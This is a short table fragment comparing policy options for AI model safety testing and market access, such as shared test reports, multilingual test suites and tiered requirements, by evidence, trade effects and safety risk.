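| Duties on the model developer | No trade studies, but the cost argument is strong | Removes repeated tests of the same model | Low if firms still test their own products |
| One test report and shared evaluators | Exporter surveys and programmes' own figures | Large help for firms selling in several small markets | A single mistake can reach every market |
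| Test suites in more languages | Evidence of gaps in English tests, none on trade | Helps local developers most | Improves safety if some questions stay secret |
| Longer deadlines | Little direct evidence | Helps firms that are growing | More time with less-tested products |
| Tiered requirements | Examples from vehicles and farming | Easier entry, but a risk of a permanent second tier | Moderate for ordinary products, too high for frontier risks |
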